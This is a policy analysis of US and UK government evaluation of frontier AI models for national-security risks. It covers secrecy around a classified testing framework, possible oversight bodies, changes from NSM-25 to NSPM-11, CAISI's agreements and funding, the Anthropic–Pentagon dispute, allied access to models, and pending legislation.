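| 28 messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; the same law; confidential business information |

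According to the index, the framework is only seven pages long, so it probably leaves much to officials' discretion. The messages show that the government had already cleared trusted partners for early access to at least one covered model. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 and may concern that release. The draft order is the only record the government offered on its legal authority.

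By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

### How good the reasons for secrecy are

The government's best argument for secrecy is that classifying the benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Even Merve Hickok, who criticises the order in Tech Policy Press, accepts this. But the questions can stay secret even if some results are published. Scale AI released DualChem's scores but not its questions, according to FedScoop.

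There is also good reason to keep some trusted partners' names secret. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies gave it. Thieves could also use a complete list to find organisations that have a powerful model before its release, some of which may have weak security. But officials could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners without naming any.

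The reasons for withholding the framework itself look weaker. The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but Obama's executive order requires them to do so document by document, under a senior official's direction. The letter also uses a standard, "grave damage", that matches none of the order's three classification levels.

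The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to report threats by promising to keep their reports confidential. It less clearly protects rules that the government wrote. The deliberative process privilege mainly protects drafts and advice, so it would not easily cover a finished policy that officials had already shown to several companies. However, the presidential communications privilege can cover final documents, and courts usually defer to the government on national security, so the government may still be able to keep the policy secret.

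Some parts of the framework may deserve protection. If it describes how the NSA stores a developer's weights, that passage could help a thief. The usual solution is to black out the passage and release the rest. The government contends that none of the 60 pages can be released, even in part, which is hard to believe about terms on intellectual property and nondisclosure.

Secrecy may also undermine the administration's other aims. Hickok doubts that foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems, or that foreign businesses will depend on models that officials can cut off overnight. She notes that the government publishes at least some of its criteria for judging the safety of drugs and cars, and keeps records of those decisions that courts can later review.

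### Who could check a secret test

People with clearances can examine a secret test on the public's behalf, but the June order provides for little of this. According to Hickok, it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. Congress and GAO could still get involved without a provision in the order.

#### Congressional committees

Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their staff do. The committees that oversee the NSA can question its director in a closed hearing, ask to see scores and cut the agency's budget if the answers are unsatisfactory. By law the president must keep the intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities, but officials might argue that testing a commercial model doesn't count as one. The committees have few people who could tell a good benchmark from a bad one. Members who find a problem usually can't describe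 it in public, so voters couldn't check their claims.

#### Inspectors general

The NSA has its own inspector general, whose staff can read classified records. They could check whether officials applied the same threshold to every model, kept proper records, and separated the people who test models from those who want to use them. A developer that suspected unfair treatment would most want these checks.

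The programme involves several agencies, so no single agency's inspector general would see all of it. The independence of inspectors general is also uncertain because the president can remove them, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

#### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president can't direct its findings. It often reviews classified programmes and publishes a version of its report without the secrets. Outsiders have no such report on the classified testing of AI models. GAO could compare how the NSA, CAISI and NNSA choose models, record results and inform developers.

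GAO's reviews often take a year or more, which is much too long to correct a decision about one model. GAO also has less power over intelligence agencies than over other agencies, because it cannot sue for records that the president has designated as concerning foreign intelligence. It could examine NNSA and CAISI more easily than the NSA.

#### A second cleared team

Having a second team check a score is the best way to find out whether it is correct, since the other bodies mostly review procedures. The team could come from a federally funded research centre, preferably one that the NSA does not sponsor. It could regrade a random sample of answers instead of repeating the whole test. If 5% of the first team's grades were wrong, regrading 60 answers would give a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

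A second team should grade the answers without seeing the original marks, and the agency should record any disagreement it cannot resolve. Officials could then publish the rate of agreement without revealing anything about weapons. An auditor would learn more from a figure such as 97% agreement than from another assurance that the test was rigorous.

#### Delayed release

Some results stop being sensitive, such as a report on a software flaw once users have installed the fix. Officials could promise to publish each evaluation a year after the test, or when the developer retires the model, unless they give a specific reason to wait longer.

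Declassifying the results later would come too late for anyone who had to decide whether to use the model, but it would let outsiders compare old verdicts with what happened afterwards. Testers who expect that comparison have a reason to be careful. Obama's executive order on classification already tells officials to set a date or event for declassification when they classify something. If they can't choose an earlier one, the normal period is ten years, by which time nobody will be using the model. Restricted Data has no automatic expiry, so each nuclear result would need a separate decision.

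## Whether governments have kept up the work as policy changed

Secrecy laws can stop private firms from running a test without ensuring that a government runs it. For that, officials need a lasting mandate to test, enough money and specialists, and developers who will hand over their models.

### How Biden divided the work

Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024, NSM-25, divided the testing among agencies. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was to lead voluntary unclassified tests of commercial models before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to act without human direction. The NSA's AI Security Center had until late February 2025 to develop rapid classified tests of how far a misused model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department took charge of nuclear risk, and several agencies were to jointly plan classified chemical and biological tests.

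Any agency that tested a model, or paid someone else to do so, had to share the results with the institute as far as secrecy rules allowed. At least once a year, the institute had to report to the President on what the tests had found, whether any fixes had worked and whether the testing methods were good enough. The institute had no role when an agency tested a model for that agency's own national-security use.

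Biden called for "enduring" testing capabilities, but any president can withdraw a presidential memorandum. Trump rescinded the executive order behind NSM-25 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but the memorandum remained in effect for another 16 months.

### What Trump's memorandum changed

On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). It treats the government mainly as a customer for AI. It directs agencies to get the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, and to ensure that no company can switch off or alter a system the armed forces depend on. The testing it orders also mostly serves the government's needs as a customer. The director of national intelligence and the Defense Department,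 acting through the NSA's director, had until early October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI.

Testing a model as a customer is different from testing it for danger to the public. An army buying a translation model wants to know whether it will mistake an offer of surrender for a threat, while NNSA wants to know whether someone else could use the same model to help design a weapon. A model that translates perfectly could still be dangerous if misused.

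| Work | Biden's NSM-25 | Public orders in force since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified tests of commercial models for hacking, chemical and biological risks | AI Safety Institute | Nothing in NSPM-11; CAISI continues under the commerce secretary |
| Classified hacking tests | NSA | NSA, Treasury and CISA, under Executive Order 14409 |
| Nuclear tests | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | No equivalent |
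| Classified chemical and biological tests | Roadmap and pilot project | No equivalent |
| Yearly reports to the President on dangers found | AI Safety Institute and Energy Department | No equivalent |
| Tests of AI that national-security agencies use | The agencies themselves | The agencies, with new standard methods |

Biden had addressed his memorandum to the commerce secretary among others. Trump left that official off his list, and NSPM-11 gives CAISI no task.

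Some of the memorandum's provisions could still support testing models for dangers to the public. The Energy Department, the NSA and others are to offer willing companies joint red-teaming exercises, although the stated aim is to protect advanced models from theft and copying. A plan for new computing facilities should include an "AI test range", if Congress funds it. A classified annex, due by early September 2026, may order the nuclear, chemical and biological tests that the public text omits.

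Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, also had a classified annex, but he put the main testing duties in the public part. A developer deciding whether to cooperate, or a member of Congress asking why a report was late, could point to a deadline in the public text. Even if Trump's annex repeats every one of those duties, few developers or members of Congress can read it.

Agencies can still test models after the rescission, because NSPM-11 leaves each agency's legal authority intact. NNSA had already been testing Claude for six months when Biden signed NSM-25. But NNSA did lose a public duty with deadlines, which matters most when a busy agency has to choose between tasks.

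The administration's stated reasons had little to do with weapons tests. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new memorandum calls NSM-25 outdated and blames it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single suppliers. It does not criticise the nuclear, chemical or biological tests. Officials may have meant to continue these tests by other means, or may not have thought much about them.

### Signs that testing continued

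The evidence that governments have kept up testing is strongest for hacking. Executive Order 14409 gave the NSA a more prominent role than it had under Biden, and CAISI tested the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. According to VandeHei's account from December, the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew.

The only visible work on chemistry and biology is unclassified. CAISI developed the DualChem questions with Scale AI and in November asked for comments on its draft guidance for uplift studies. Neither shows whether the Energy Department ever started the classified pilot project that Biden wanted.

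The last detailed public account of NNSA testing a commercial model is Anthropic's, from August 2025. Trump rescinded NSM-25 ten months later, so the rescission can't explain why no such account appeared in the months before it. The lack of later accounts isn't strong evidence that the tests stopped. The public learned of the first tests months after they began, mostly because Anthropic chose to discuss them, and a company in a legal fight with the government has less reason to publicize such a partnership.

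### CAISI's agreements

CAISI is the best place to look for continuity because it has worked under both presidents. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In November it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce so that specialists from other agencies could take part.

The Trump administration kept both the agreements and the taskforce but changed the institute's name and tone. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, CAISI, on 3 June 2025, he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk. FedScoop judged that the institute's main job looked much the same. Its new list of tasks, which SSTI reproduced, included voluntary agreements with private evaluators as well as developers.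 CAISI therefore already has a policy basis for using private assurance firms, at least for unclassified work.

Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of developers with such agreements to five. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month if the count began with the first agreements. NIST stated that the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which means the developers have accepted that such tests may happen. It did not claim that all the evaluations were classified or that it had published them.

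The taskforce's role is similarly loose, since other agencies may take part in CAISI's tests but do not have to. This flexibility may have helped the arrangement survive a change of president, because a new administration had little to object to. It also means an agency could stop sending people without breaking any public rule.

### CAISI's leaders and money

Commerce hired a new director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired them within days, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Chris Fall took over in time for the May agreements but resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent head in November. Other staff have also left.

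A developer can sign an agreement with an office even when its director changes, and the tests evidently continued through some of this turnover. But comparing this year's model with last year's depends on people who remember how they ran the earlier test. Departures can disrupt classified tests more than unclassified ones, because a successor needs a clearance before reading the old files.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. The critics have the better argument when a particular model's release is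 at stake, because White House offices have negotiated releases directly with developers, as they did with OpenAI over GPT-5.6. An evaluator who reports to the negotiators may feel pressure to reach findings that suit their position.

The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains that CAISI became CAISSI after Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the center as industry's main contact.

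A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). The report is due around February 2027 and could again change who does the testing.

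CAISI receives $10 million a year. At two evaluations a month, that is about $400,000 each, even if CAISI spent nothing on research, guidance or anything else, and a single secure room can cost more than that. CAISI therefore probably can't pay for many classified tests itself and has to rely on the staff, computers and buildings of agencies such as the NSA and NNSA. Those agencies have other priorities, and the Congressional Research Service points out that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing funds and leaves the resources for benchmarking unclear.

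### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government's relations with Anthropic, the developer whose classified tests the public knows most about, broke down in early 2026. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, traces the quarrel to contract talks in February. Anthropic insisted that the Defense Department not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. He declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. In September the matter was still in court, and many agencies were still using Claude in some way.

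The designation doesn't seem to have stopped tests of hacking ability. The government tested Fable 5 about four months into the dispute, and the NSA was trying out Mythos even though it is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. In September, Anthropic reportedly gave American testers early access to Mythos 5.1.

It is harder to tell whether NNSA's nuclear-risk testing of AI models continued. A ban on federal contracts restricts what companies supply to the government, so it may not affect CAISI's agreements, which are for research and testing. But NNSA had tested Claude on a system that Anthropic and Amazon prepared for government use, and Trump's instruction to stop using Anthropic's technology could easily have covered that system. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has announced an end to the work.

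NSPM-11 offers a way around such bans. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by keeping the power to disable a system the military depends on. But agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". They must report each exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

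The clause is sensible, because a model is just as dangerous after the government stops buying it. Its weakness is that exceptions are optional and temporary. An agency head who wanted to test a blacklisted company's models for three years would need at least three exceptions, and the president's advisers would hear about each one, so a cautious official might prefer to test another company's model. The blacklisted company also has to agree to the testing. Anthropic kept cooperating with American testers while it fought the Pentagon in court, but another developer might not.

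### Britain's money and its lack of legal power

UK AISI has been more stable than CAISI. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023, and the next Labour government kept it, but renamed it and put more emphasis on security. According to the Associated Press, its budget is about eight times CAISI's, which would make it around $80 million a year. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and with attracting strong technical staff, although it pays less than private companies.

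The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could change this. It relies on the goodwill of developers, the most important of which are in another country.

On 6 December 2026 Britain's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. He argued that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology developed overseas.

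His worry is reasonable. A British law could forbid a company from selling an untested model in Britain, and the company could respond by launching there late or not at all. The problem would be worse if the US government told the developer to withhold the model while the British government required it for testing. However, voluntary access has proved fragile too, and a country that relies on developers to volunteer has little to bargain with when they stop.

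Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should depend less on early access and do more to build up private assurance. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes already use its free testing software, Inspect. The institute could also set requirements for British firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body, UKAS, could certify the firms that meet them. Much of this testing could happen after a model's release, when developers can't keep it from testers as easily. But ministers would have to widen the institute's remit, since it is a security research body. The proposal also wouldn't replace testing before release, when faults are cheapest to fix.

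### Whether American rules keep models from allies

In 2026 the United States twice made it harder for allied governments to examine American models, and both times it changed course within weeks.

The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to foreign governments as well as foreign customers. An American official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems. The European Commission had only just gained access to Anthropic's latest models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The policy researcher Helen Toner objected that export control was a poor tool because allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence just then. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends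 mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence about what the models can do.

Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no reason. British officials saw the decision as Anthropic falling into line with the Trump administration, although no public evidence shows that anyone in Washington asked for it. Around the same time, Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

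The White House did make the request, reported by Politico on 24 September, that American agencies review new models first. Kelly (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that the institute faced losing early access to an Anthropic model. The administration withdrew the request 17 days later. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with Trump.

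By December, no published American rule stopped a developer from sharing an unreleased model with Britain, though Conner notes that the unpublished framework for covered models might. Nothing public prevents the White House from repeating its request.

There is a reasonable case for an American review coming first, since a new model's hacking skills could threaten American networks before anyone else has studied them. The effect on British testing depends on how long that review takes. If it took two weeks of a six-week testing period, British testers could still report a flaw in time for the developer to fix it before release, but if it took all six, they would be testing a product already on sale.

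The two presidential memoranda show a longer-term change in the American approach to sharing with allies. Biden told officials to look at barriers to sharing AI models with allies and to study joint development with some of them. In NSPM-11, Trump asks for a strategy to share American findings about foreign AI threats. Allies can learn from such findings but can't use them to check an American assessment of an American model.

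### Bills that would put testing into law

A statute would make the testing bodies more secure, because a president cannot revoke it alone. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, which has made the most visible progress, would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

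The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's present budget but only about a quarter of the British institute's. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many top technical experts CAISI could hire. The cap may matter as much as the money, since a small number of specialists can't attend to five developers and several kinds of weapon at once.

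Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a tougher system in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create an Energy Department programme of standard and classified tests, with independent third-party assessments where feasible. Developers could not deploy the most advanced systems without taking part, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would come closest to establishing a permanent core of government testing while leaving room for private assurance. The Energy Department already has nuclear knowledge and secure laboratories, but it would need to build up or borrow much of the hacking expertise that the NSA now has.

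| Proposal | What it would do about testing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | Establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year | Approved by a House committee in June; not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Require developers to take part in Energy Department tests | Introduced in the Senate; not law |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Require evaluations of certain models before deployment | Introduced in the House; not law |
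| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Set out security testing for frontier models | Discussion draft in July |

The Center for American Progress cites two more bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address frontier risks. It wants Congress to let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure and court review.

Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would combine a statute for CAISI with rules on frontier safety and limits on state AI laws. This could bring CAISI more support from companies that want a single national rule. It could also delay a measure that passed its committee with no votes against, because overriding state laws is far more controversial than funding a testing office.

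The proposals differ on which agency should lead. Obernolte would build on the Commerce Department's unit, Hawley and Blumenthal would choose the Energy Department, and Trump's executive order has already given the NSA the most prominent job. The sponsors have little time to settle this, because any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.
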